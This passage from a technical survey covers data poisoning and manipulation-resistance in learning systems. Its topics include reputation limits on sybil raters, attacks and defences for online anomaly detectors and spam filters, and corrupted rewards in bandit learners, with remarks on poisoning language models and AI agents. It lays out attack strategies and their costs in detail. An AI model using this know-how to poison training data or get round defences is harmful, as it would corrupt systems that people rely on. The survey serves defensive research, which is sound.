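The theorem has two weaknesses that matter for an agent. First, it counts all errors equally. An attacker could build a reputation by rating hundreds of harmless films accurately, then use it to recommend a single fraudulent repair firm. Net error would stay within the limit, but the film ratings would not help the firm's victims. A developer could give more weight to errors about payments or medicine, though someone would have to decide in advance which subjects are dangerous.

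The measure is also what Resnick and Sami call myopic, meaning that it covers the immediate change in a prediction and ignores any effect on how the system treats later ratings. They regard delayed attacks as a particular threat to recommenders, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out how a rating will affect future predictions. Someone poisoning an agent that trains on ratings is trying to cause exactly this delayed effect, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

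### What honest newcomers lose

A lower starting reputation makes an attack more expensive, but it also makes the system ignore more of the information from honest newcomers. In the example above, a small reputation grows by about half with each accurate rating. The next table uses that growth rate and the US price of 26 cents, and assumes the attacker wants to cause a total damage of 10.

| Starting reputation | Accounts needed, at least | Price of the accounts | Accurate ratings before full influence |
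|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | $26 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | $260 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | $2,600 | 19 |

From the first row to the last, the attack becomes 100 times as expensive, while a newcomer needs fewer than three times as many ratings. Resnick and Sami prove more generally that the total information lost from each honest rater, across everything that person rates, is at most proportional to log(n/c).

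This approach works much less well for people who rate rarely. Someone who starts at 0.001 and supplies three excellent ratings in a year still has almost no influence at the end of it. Experts on obscure subjects fare worst, because an account earns no influence until the target user rates the same item, and few people try obscure items. The average error may hardly reflect this loss, because obscure items contribute little to it.

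No algorithm can avoid this loss in general. *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information from each genuine rater, and that the amount also grows with log(n/c). The proof uses attackers who guess at random. If 1,000 sybil accounts guess whether ten items are good or bad, about one will get all ten right by luck. A perfect record over ten items therefore can't show that an account is honest, and a system that trusted accounts this early would also trust some of the guessers.

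A recommender that is safe against an attacker with unlimited accounts therefore has to ignore everyone's input. A defender who can't make accounts hard to get must make some other part of the attack hard.

### Charging for influence when accounts are nearly free

The problem is worse when the users are AI agents, because one person can run thousands of them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a shared knowledge base in which every new agent starts with a minimum weight and earns more through contributions that others review. Enough newcomers can still outweigh established members, even at the minimum weight. The protocol also makes agents wait before they gain influence, but the paper describes this as a weak barrier to a patient attacker and also recommends limits on the rate of activity.

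*Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for markets where AI agents buy services, ties influence to money. Its central theorem is that an attacker who has paid m dollars to providers outside its control can inflate the rating of a provider it controls by at most m, however many accounts it opens.

This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's result, because a newcomer who has spent nothing has no influence. The net cost of an attack may be less than m, since the attacker receives the services it pays for and may be able to use or resell them. A user's spending is also a poor guide to how much an agent should learn from that person about, say, medicine.

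### Finding a later truth for a language model

The Influence Limiter needs the target's own opinion of each item. This is easy to get for film recommendations, because people watch the film and rate it, but someone who asks a chatbot how to settle a quarrel with a sister may never report how it went. If a model is shared and the target is everyone who uses it, the attacker's accounts are also part of the target and can help decide which ratings were right. An assistant that learns separately for one person avoids this second problem, as long as the opinion comes from that person.

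Some tasks do provide an independent answer. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation company that asks drivers about congestion and trains a language model on their answers. Road sensors later reveal who was right; California has nearly 40,000 of them. After each round, the company changes a driver's weight w to

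w′ = w(1 − α·e)

where e is the driver's average squared error and α sets how severely the company punishes mistakes. Every weight shrinks, but those of accurate drivers shrink more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

The form of the penalty affects whether drivers gain by exaggerating. Hao and Duan describe a cruder rule that gives a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60%, but 0.6 for claiming at least 80%. Under the squared-error rule, drivers get the highest expected weight by reporting what they believe.

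Hao and Duan prove that the system's average error approaches that of the best single driver over successive rounds. If the sensors are wrong with probability ε, independently of what drivers report, the gap between the two grows by at most 2ε. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

These guarantees cover people who want influence or payment for themselves, but not a poisoner who will sacrifice an account's weight to teach the model one particular falsehood. Everyone in the initial group also starts with a weight of 1, so an attacker who registers many accounts at the beginning has a lot of influence before the first sensor reading.

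Newcomers who start with less weight may take a long time to gain influence. By Hao and Duan's formula, a more accurate worker overtakes an established one within ln(w_old/w_new)/(αΔ) rounds, where Δ is the difference in their average squared errors. Hao and Duan call this quick, but with their settings for five workers and 500 rounds, α is about 0.053. If Δ is 0.2, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established worker's weight could then need 216 rounds, which is more than four years with the weekly updates they give as an example.

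### Reputation without a later truth

When there is no independent answer to check ratings against, a system can judge raters by whether they agree with the consensus. The largest public test of this idea is Community Notes, the programme on the social network X in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Its algorithm favours notes that people with opposing political views find helpful, but after adjusting for those views, it gives every rater equal influence on a note's score.

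Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, added a reputation ρ for each rater. They model the rating that person i gives note j as

rᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + ρᵢβⱼ + γᵢδⱼ + noise

where μ is the average rating, αᵢ is the rater's general generosity, βⱼ is the note's quality, and γᵢδⱼ is the political fit between the two. A rater whose ratings follow quality closely gets a high ρ and more influence on the estimates of βⱼ. Someone who votes purely by politics gets a low one, even if those votes are very consistent.

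On 45 million real ratings, the method matched the existing algorithm's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings, so this defence seems to help honest users. The test compared each algorithm's estimates with its own later ones, so it couldn't detect a bias present in both. But the method also did better on synthetic data where Goyal and colleagues knew each note's true quality.

The protection is modest. Replacing the ratings of 1,000 established accounts with partisan, random or uniformly positive ones lowered those accounts' average ρ to 0.475, compared with 1.0 for honest raters. An attacker who rated in these ways would need roughly twice as many accounts to have the same influence. In a second test, groups of accounts with genuine histories attacked good notes together, and the new method reduced the mean squared shift in the notes' scores by 8–39%. Because that measure is squared, a typical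 score moved only about 22% less even in the best case.

One reason is that a new account starts with ρ near 1, which is full influence. Goyal and colleagues discuss starting ρ near zero, which would resist manipulation better but make the system slower to judge new notes. They also concede that an attacker could build a reputation by rating many notes honestly and then exploit it on a few, and that a coordinated group can shift the consensus by which the system judges everyone. The Influence Limiter is safe from the second attack only because its verdict comes from outside the raters.

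Jay Baxter, a designer of Community Notes, describes further defences that X uses. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and can compare the people who chose to rate a note with a random sample of raters. It may also treat accounts with very similar rating histories as one person. Merging them forces an attacker to give each fake account a different history, but honest people who happen to think alike also lose influence.

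Community Notes could also become a source of training data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training language models to write notes, with the algorithm's quality score as the reward. Anyone who could change the scores would then influence what the model learns.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) puts reputation directly into a model's training. It estimates each rater's reliability from disagreements and lets less reliable comparisons change the model less. This requires a lasting identifier for every rater. One of the paper's two datasets lacked these, so the researchers used a rough substitute. A company that deletes identifiers to protect its users' privacy has the same problem.

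Many of these methods also give each rater a single reliability score for all subjects, a limitation noted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human ratings. As with Ilagan's method, an attacker can exploit this by lying about only one subject. Separate scores for each subject would prevent that, but honest people would have to prove themselves again in each new subject. With a starting reputation of 0.01 and 20 subjects, the 13 accurate ratings in the earlier example would become 260.

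## Anomaly detectors that relearn what is normal

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever differs from it too much. Security teams use anomaly detectors to catch attacks on web servers and viruses in email, including ones nobody has seen before. Because normal activity changes, many detectors keep learning from the traffic they monitor, so anyone who can send traffic can supply some of their training data. A web request often comes from a stranger with no account, so a reputation system has no record to judge the sender by, and the protection has to come from how the detector learns.

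Researchers have proved how much effort an attack takes against one very simple detector, the sphere detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed. The attacker sends acceptable requests that lie on the sphere's edge, which drags its centre towards a harmful request. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) write in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* that the problem arose in the design of virus and intrusion detectors, and that Nelson and Joseph were the first to analyse it.

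Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, assume that the attacker knows both the algorithm and the centre's current position. This is reasonable, since someone who can watch traffic to the same server can use that traffic to estimate the centre.

### Averaging everything

If the detector averages everything it has ever accepted, an attacker can move the average less with each request. Shifting it by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) requests, where N is the number of data points the detector started with. With 1,000 honest requests to start from, a shift of three radii takes at least 19,086 requests, 12,697 of them for the third radius.

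The bound assumes that the detector updates after every request. Barreno and colleagues also analysed an attacker who has only a limited number of retraining rounds. Adding N starting points to their analysis gives a cost for T rounds of

N[(T/(T − D))^T − 1]

because the attacker does best by multiplying the number of requests in the average by the same factor in every round. With weekly retraining, moving the centre three radii takes about 255,000 requests in four weeks, 34,000 in ten weeks and 21,000 in a year. In three weeks it is impossible. Retraining less often therefore makes a quick attack much more expensive, but it hardly affects a patient attacker.

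### Keeping a fixed window

Kloft and Laskov point out that keeping all the data defeats the purpose of relearning, because this week's traffic hardly changes an average over years. They analysed detectors that keep n examples and discard one whenever they accept another. In the version easiest to analyse, the detector subtracts an average example instead of a particular one. Each request at the edge then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, so a shift of D radii takes nD requests. With a window of 1,000, a shift of three radii takes 3,000 requests, compared with 19,086 when the detector keeps all the data.

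Changing which example is discarded doesn't help much. If it is chosen at random, the attacker needs the same number of requests on average. Kloft and Laskov treat discarding the oldest example as similar, but the same arithmetic suggests that the attacker then needs even fewer. Each of the first 1,000 attack requests replaces an honest one near the original centre, so the steps grow as the centre moves away, and moving it three radii takes only about 1,700 requests.

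Another rule discards the example nearest to the new one, which should keep the remaining examples diverse. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation with a window of 100 examples, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack requests. When the data had many dimensions, the centre moved faster than under the averaging rule.

A long memory also makes the detector slower to learn from honest changes. Suppose honest users' traffic shifts, but by little enough that the detector still accepts it. A detector that started with 1,000 examples and keeps everything needs 19,000 new ones to move its centre 95% of the way to the new normal, while the averaging window of 1,000 needs about 3,000. Keeping everything therefore multiplies honest users' waiting time by 6.3 (H) and the number of requests needed for a three-radius attack by 6.4 (A), so A/H is about 1. For a target only 0.18 radii away,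 the attacker needs 10% more requests, 197 instead of 180, while honest users still wait 6.3 times as long. These ratios of A to H stay the same however much data the detector has accumulated.

### An attacker with a limited share

Both calculations let the attacker supply everything the detector accepts. A real server also receives honest requests, and these pull the centre back. Let v be the attacker's share of the accepted data. When the centre has moved D radii, the honest requests lie on average D radii behind it, and its expected position after the next request is

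D + [v − (1 − v)D]/n

The backward pull grows with D, and the centre stops advancing when the two forces balance, at v/(1 − v) radii. The factor v/(1 − v) is the number of attack requests per honest one. An attacker with 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii. Kloft and Laskov (2010) conclude in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that an attack needing a larger shift fails even with infinite effort.

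The attacker gets most of the available shift quickly. With a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, the centre moves half of the 0.053 radii after about 730 accepted requests, only about 36 of them the attacker's, and 95% after about 3,150. If the detector keeps everything, the maximum shift is the same, but the centre needs about 22,000 requests to cover 95% of it. The maximum depends on honest traffic, and the detector's memory only affects how soon the attacker reaches it.

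The next table compares the three levels of effort required of the attacker. The two middle columns assume the attacker supplies all the new data. The last column gives the share of new data that the attacker must exceed when honest requests also arrive.

| Distance in radii | Requests if the detector keeps everything (N = 1,000) | Requests with a window of 1,000 | Share of accepted data |
|---|---|---|---|
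| 0.06 | 62 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

The ceiling applies to the expected position, so a particular run can exceed it. Kloft and Laskov's formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of as much as 0.024 radii with a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, which is nearly half the ceiling. An attacker who needs the detector to accept a harmful request only once could wait for a lucky fluctuation. A larger window reduces this risk but slows adaptation.

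The proof also assumes that the average of honest traffic stays the same throughout the attack. If it drifts towards the attacker's target, honest requests help move the centre there. This assumption fits poorly with a detector that relearns because traffic changes.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and used a random sample of 2,950 as normal traffic. The harmful requests came from 20 real exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

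When the attacker controlled all the new data, poisoning the detector required replacing only 2% to 35% of a 250-request window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as the theory for the averaging rule allows, because the attacker had to build valid web requests and could only approximate the ideal points.

The exploits lay very close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere. The exponential bound gives almost no extra protection at these distances, as the first two rows of the table show. The attacker's share of the accepted traffic mattered much more. Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need a 5.5% share for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the farthest. In simulations, the attack for the nearest exploit failed with a share of 4.5% and succeeded with 6%, while the attack for the farthest failed with 14% and succeeded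 with 16%.

Kloft and Laskov suggest that generating so much traffic on a very popular site would be prohibitively expensive. On a site with a million honest requests a day, an attacker would have to send about 180,000 more to make up 15.2% of the traffic. But the Fraunhofer server received only about 14,500 requests a day, so about 2,600 attack requests a day would have been enough, and a script can send that many in minutes. The same detector is therefore much easier to poison on a site with little traffic.

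### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The ceiling depends on the detector accepting every honest request, however far the centre has moved. In practice, as the centre moves, honest requests on the side it is moving away from begin to fall outside the sphere. This raises the attacker's share of the accepted data, so the centre moves faster.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false alarm rate, which is the fraction of honest requests that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the developer stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state. They prove that the expected shift then stays below

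[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

provided that honest data are spread symmetrically around the original centre in the direction of the attack. With a 5% share and a limit of 0.5%, the ceiling is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the 0.053 for a detector that accepts all honest requests. With a limit of 2.5%, it rises to 0.080.

In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation. They suggest holding new traffic in a cache, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The cache has to be large. If the normal false-alarm rate is 0.1%, about one in 70 samples of 500 honest requests will contain three or more false alarms, breaching the limit without any attack. Someone also has to determine which rejected requests were honest.

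The remedy also makes the detector less useful. Genuine changes in traffic cause false alarms too, so the rule can stop the detector from learning when it needs to adapt. Rolling back discards what the detector learned from legitimate traffic along with what it learned from the attacker. Someone who cannot get a harmful request accepted might trigger rollbacks on purpose to keep the detector out of date.

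Nelson (2010), in the dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested "Boiling Frog" attacks on a detector that monitored a large computer network and retrained every week. The attacker added junk traffic and increased its volume by a fixed percentage each week. Increases of 5% or 15% made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

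Nelson also tested Antidote, a detector designed to be less sensitive to corrupted data. It performed about as well as the original detector on clean traffic, and 10% junk traffic reduced its accuracy only slightly. Some protection is therefore possible with little disadvantage to honest users, at least for this kind of data.

### Rejecting examples that make results worse

Spam filters face a similar problem, since their training data include whatever spammers send. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. To classify a message, it combines the scores of the words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail, then labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

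In the study, an organisation periodically retrained the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the text of messages but not their headers, and the filter always learned from these messages as spam. The attacker could still make the filter block legitimate mail by sending spam with a very wide vocabulary. When the attacker sent about 1% of the 10,000 training messages, the strongest practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most people would probably turn it off.

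Measured in words, the attacker's share was much larger than 1%, because the attack messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original messages together, or roughly 87% of the total. A limit on an attacker's share protects the system only if the share is measured in whatever changes what the system learns. The sphere detector ignores anything outside its radius, so no single request can move it far, but SpamBayes had no comparable limit on the number of words in a message.

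Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures each message's effect on the filter before allowing it into the training set. The developer draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their results. After five repetitions with different samples, the developer rejects the message if it made the filter noticeably worse on average.

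In a small trial with 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages, RONI rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate test messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups. An attacker who knew the threshold could presumably stay below it by sending weaker messages, but would need more of them. The trial didn't test this.

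RONI failed against a narrower attack meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages and correct guesses for only 30% of the target's words, the attacker changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. RONI could not distinguish these attack messages from ordinary spam because they hardly affect any mail except the target, which hasn't arrived yet and so can't be among the test messages. Any test of this kind on an AI agent would have the same weakness if the trusted examples don't cover the behaviour that the attacker wants to change.

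RONI can also reject legitimate training messages. If a company moves into a new line of business, its first messages on the subject may make the filter worse on a test set drawn from old mail. The test set must also be free of poison, or the developer will be measuring each message against the attacker's examples.

Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence that leaves the attack messages in and adjusts the score thresholds for labelling a message spam or legitimate. The attack raises the scores of all mail, so spam should still rank above legitimate mail. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even when only 1% of the messages were the attacker's, it labelled almost all real spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort that spam themselves.

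### Certificates against attackers who adapt

An attacker who can watch a system learn may change tactics in response. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied this with a teacher-student model, a standard simplification in which one program supplies the correct labels and another learns to reproduce them. The attacker alters the labels before they reach the learner. For simple linear learners, they proved that accuracy drops abruptly once the strength of the attack passes a critical value, so a system can appear to work well until shortly before it fails. Attacks that only maximised immediate damage were very effective, especially when the learner updated on small batches.

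Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, look for a certificate, a proved upper limit on the harm that any attacker who adapts during training can do. Earlier certificates covered only attackers who choose all their poisoned examples before training starts. In the paper's model, the attacker supplies each new example with a fixed probability, after seeing the learner's complete history. The attacker can use any strategy, but the examples must come from a permitted set, such as those that pass an outlier filter.

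The defender invents a function λ that gives every possible state θ of the learner a score, roughly for how useful that state would be to the attacker later on. If h(θ) is the harm the learner does in state θ, and θ′ is its state after the next example, then the long-run average harm can't exceed the largest value of

E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + h(θ)

over all states and all permitted examples. The attacker can do harm now or move the learner to a state that allows more harm later, and this expression counts both. Over many steps the changes in λ largely cancel, leaving the harm. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a uselessly high one.

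The sphere detector is an example in which the permitted set moves with the centre. Let the harm be the displacement D, and choose λ = nD/(1 − v). One step changes the expected displacement by at most [v − (1 − v)D]/n, so λ changes by at most v/(1 − v) − D. Adding the harm D gives a bound of v/(1 − v), which is Kloft and Laskov's ceiling again. Because this bound holds wherever the centre is, no adaptive strategy can beat it on average.

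Bose and colleagues also use the certificate to design learners. They choose the settings that minimise the error on clean data plus κ times the certified harm, where κ reflects how much the developer cares about attacks. One such setting is the strength of regularisation, which keeps pulling the learner's estimate back towards zero. In their simple example of estimating an average, regularisation with strength σ divides the final estimate by 1 + σ. At σ = 0.25, this reduces the attacker's influence by 20%, but it also reduces the influence of honest data by the same proportion.

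The certificate depends on an assumed value for the attacker's share. If sybil accounts let the attacker double that share, the developer has to calculate a new, weaker limit. Such a proof therefore complements the account rules of recommender systems but can't replace them.

### Why the bounds don't transfer to large neural networks

Bose and colleagues can calculate their limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, but using it requires finding the worst case over every possible state of the learner, which nobody knows how to do for a network with billions of weights. RONI is also hard to apply to language models. Training SpamBayes on 20 messages takes almost no time because the program only counts words, but a language model would need a separate training run for each candidate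 lesson, and the effect of one example would usually be too small to measure.

When the sphere's centre moves by D radii, we can calculate which requests the detector now accepts, but no comparable rule connects a change in a neural network's weights to a change in its behaviour. Limiting how far each example moves the weights would therefore not limit harm.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data puts a ceiling on how far they can move the learner only if honest examples pull it back. Every honest request does this to the sphere, because it has only one centre. A language model learns many things at once, and honest conversations about cooking do little to correct a false lesson about repair firms. Suppose an attacker supplies 500 conversations about one repair firm, and honest users supply 10,000 conversations, only 20 of them about repairs. The attacker has less than 5% of all the data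 but 96% of the data on repairs. If the sphere's formula applied to that subject alone, the ceiling would be 25 radii instead of 0.05. This may partly explain why, in some experiments on language models, a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough however much clean data there was.

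## Agents that learn from rewards an attacker can alter

An agent that learns from rewards, which are numbers scoring the results of its actions, gets information only about the actions it takes, whereas a spam filter receives every message regardless of its earlier decisions. If an attacker makes a good action look bad, the agent may stop taking it and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

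### Bandits, regret and corruption

The simplest model of such learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K options and receives a random reward, usually between 0 and 1. It doesn't know the options' average rewards, and it sees only the reward from the option it chose. An advertising platform has this problem when it chooses an advert for each page view and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks. It has to divide its page views between the advert that has done best so far and others that might turn out better. Reinforcement learning is the more general problem in which an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, as a move does in chess.

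Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the best option from the start:

regret = Σₜ (μ* − μₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and μₜ that of the option chosen in round t. If 30% of visitors click on the best advert and 20% on another, showing the worse one adds 0.1 to the regret. Choosing between the two at random for a million rounds would give a regret of about 50,000. Good learners have much lower regret, because it grows only with the logarithm of T.

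Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a measure of how much an attacker interferes. One of their examples is click fraud, where bots keep triggering a rival's advert without clicking on it, so that the platform's estimate of its popularity falls. The total corruption is

C = Σₜ maxᵢ |r̃ᵢₜ − rᵢₜ|

where rᵢₜ is the honest reward of option i in round t and r̃ᵢₜ is the altered one. Only the largest change in each round counts. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, one fake visit adds at most 1 to C, so an attacker who wants a corruption of 1,000 has to pay for at least 1,000 visits.

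### Why a few altered rewards can be enough

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who intercepts a learner's rewards and can alter any of them after seeing which option the learner chose. The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular inferior option almost every time. They proved that, against two common learners, the total change needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For 1,000,000 rounds, the natural logarithm is about 14.

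The attacker leaves the rewards of the target option alone and lowers the others. Once the other options look worse, the learner rarely tests them, and the attacker only has to alter a reward when it does. Raising the target's rewards instead would take far more tampering, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round.

One of the two learners, epsilon-greedy, usually chooses the option with the best average reward so far but sometimes picks at random. If it picks at random with probability 1/t in round t, it does so about 14 times in a million rounds. With two options, about seven of those picks are the option the attacker wants it to avoid, so the attacker has to alter only about seven rewards. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, where the average reward of the attacker's target was 0.1 lower than the best option's, the learner chose the target 9,994 times under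 attack and six times without the attack.

The other learner, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(8 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times it has chosen that option. (The constant 8 varies between versions.) The second term grows slowly for a neglected option, so UCB always returns to it eventually. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, proved that in a long enough run UCB chooses every option at least ln(t/2) times, whatever rewards it receives. That is 13 times in a million rounds. An attacker therefore can't succeed with a total change that grows more slowly than log T.

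The actual number can be much larger than 14. If the target's average reward is 0.5 and the attacker replaces every other reward with 0, the formula implies that UCB tests a rejected option about 420 times in a million rounds, which is still only 0.04% of the rewards.

Jun and colleagues put no limit on how far the attacker can change a single reward. In their test of UCB, a large change at the start made the better option look so bad that the learner chose it only twice in ten million rounds. Keeping every reward between 0 and 1 rules out changes that large. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than the common learners that experiment at random.

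A developer can also make the learner experiment more. If epsilon-greedy kept picking at random in 1% of rounds, it would test the rejected option about 5,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker would have to alter about 5,000 rewards instead of seven. When there was no attack, honest users would also get the worse option about 5,000 times, which is 700 times as often as before but still only one round in 200.

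### Learning at several speeds

Lykouris and colleagues started from a learner that tests all the options in rotation and permanently drops any that is clearly worse than another. It gives each option a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the option's true average reward and narrows as tests accumulate, and drops an option when its interval lies entirely below another's. An attacker who corrupts the rewards during an initial period proportional to log T can get the best option dropped.

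Widening each interval by C/n, where n is the number of tests, would prevent this. But the developer would have to know C in advance, and the agent would learn more slowly even when nobody was attacking.

Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of the learner at different rates. In each round, the algorithm picks one copy at random to make the choice and learn from the result. It picks copy 2 a quarter of the time, copy 3 an eighth, and so on, with copy 1 taking the remaining rounds. The fast copies therefore make most of the choices, but when a slow copy drops an option, all the faster copies drop it too, which lets the slow copies correct the fast ones' mistakes.

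For example, a million rounds require about 20 copies. Copy 10 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being picked each round, so it makes about 977 choices in all. If an attacker corrupts 1,000 rounds, copy 10 makes the choice in only about one of them. With two options, that one corrupted reward shifts an average by at most about 0.002, which is too little to mislead the copy.

The algorithm works without being given C, and its regret without an attack is only slightly worse than an ordinary learner's. With an attack, the regret grows roughly in proportion to KC/Δ, where Δ is the difference in average reward between the best option and the next best. It grows because corrupted rewards may lead a fast copy to keep choosing a bad option until a copy slow enough to resist the corruption drops it. That slower copy acts in about one round in C and needs about 1/Δ² tests, so the correction takes about C/Δ²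 rounds, each adding Δ to the regret.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the extra regret to about KC. For two options whose average rewards differ by 0.1 and a corruption of 1,000, this is about 2,000 instead of 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's algorithm, BARBAR, works in phases, each roughly four times as long as the last. It estimates how far each option falls short of the best using only data from the previous phase. It then tests options that look bad less often but never drops them, so corruption in one phase can't permanently exclude an option.

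BARBAR also mixes its tests at random into each phase, so the attacker can't tell in advance which rounds will test a neglected option. Suppose 500 of a phase's 100,000 rounds test that option. An attacker who knew which ones could lower the option's average reward by 0.1 by changing rewards by a total of 50. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to corrupt rounds throughout the phase, and Gupta and colleagues' bound implies that the same drop requires a total change of at least 5,000, ignoring random error.

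No algorithm can avoid some damage. If the attacker makes two options look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess between them, and when one always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, it loses about C/2 in reward. But to make BARBAR lose a fixed share of all possible reward, the attacker has to corrupt a fixed share of all rounds. When the number of rounds, T, rises from a million to a hundred million, the corruption needed rises 100-fold. Against an ordinary learner, it grows only with the logarithm of T, which rises from 14 to 18.

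These are growth rates, and the constants they omit matter for honest users. With the constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof, two options and a 5% chance of failure, the first phase lasts about 18,000 rounds. If the options' average rewards differ by 0.1, BARBAR chooses them equally often for the first million rounds, with a regret of about 50,000 even without an attacker. A developer would presumably use smaller constants, which would weaken the guarantee.

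Researchers have since extended corruption-robust learning to other problems, including ranked lists in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025).

### Whether the attacker sees the choice first

Both defences assume a weak attacker, who must commit to a change before the learner chooses, whereas a strong attacker sees the choice first. Rangi and colleagues proved that a strong attacker can defeat any learner whose normal regret grows like log T or a power of it, and that the expected number of changes the attacker needs grows in the same way. BARBAR's regret includes a factor of about (log T)², which is about 190 for a million rounds, so it loses most of its protection against a strong attacker.

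A bot that commits click fraud is a weak attacker. It has to spend resources on a visit before it knows which advert the platform will show, and it can't alter anyone else's clicks. Users who can only rate their own conversations are weak attackers too. A strong attacker would need access to the developer's systems. Jun and colleagues point out that large services often record choices and rewards separately and join them later, so someone who broke into the joining step could see both.

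The logarithmic figure for how much a strong attacker must change the rewards is also an average, so a particular attack may require much more. Rangi and colleagues describe an algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues that better resists a strong attacker when there is a hard limit on the total change. Even if the learner doesn't know the limit, the attack can succeed only if the limit is at least on the order of √T, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000.

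### Checking some of the rewards

If an attacker can alter every reward, no algorithm that relies on those rewards alone can succeed. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the learner pay to see the true reward in some rounds, for example through an audit. The paid ratings that Meta collected for BlenderBot 3 served a similar purpose.

In their simplest method, the learner checks every reward until it is almost certain which option is best, then chooses that option for the remaining rounds and ignores all further rewards. For two options, the expected number of checks grows like

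log T / Δ²

With a million rounds and a difference of 0.1, this is about 1,400 checks, ignoring constants, or 0.14% of all rewards. With a difference of 0.01, it is about 138,000. Regret stays as low as it would be without an attack, even if the attacker alters every unchecked reward. Rangi and colleagues also proved that the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to log T for this to hold.

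However, a learner that ignores all further rewards has stopped learning, so it would not detect a change in which option is best. An agent in a changing world would have to repeat the checks. A developer who restarted the learning after every million rounds would need another 1,400 checks each time.

A fixed limit of B checks gives weaker protection, because B checks may be too few to tell similar options apart. Against an attacker who can alter rewards without limit, the worst-case regret is at least proportional to T√(K/B), so halving the regret takes four times as many checks. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the total of regret and checks is at least on the order of T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds.

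Rangi and colleagues also added checks to BARBAR. Against a weak attacker, the extra regret is then roughly the smaller of C and T/√B. With 10,000 checks (B) in a million rounds (T), T/√B is 10,000, so an attacker gains little by raising the corruption (C) above 10,000.

### Environments that resist poisoning

The options so far have been unrelated, so an attacker could lower the estimate for one without affecting the others. Many systems instead describe each option by its features and learn how much each feature is worth. One altered reward then changes the estimates for many options, which can help or hinder the attacker. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) showed that some attacks on such a system can succeed only if the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to T.

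Their numerical example can be restated with dishes on a menu. Suppose a dish's average rating is α times its spiciness plus β times its portion size, and the true values of α and β are both 1.

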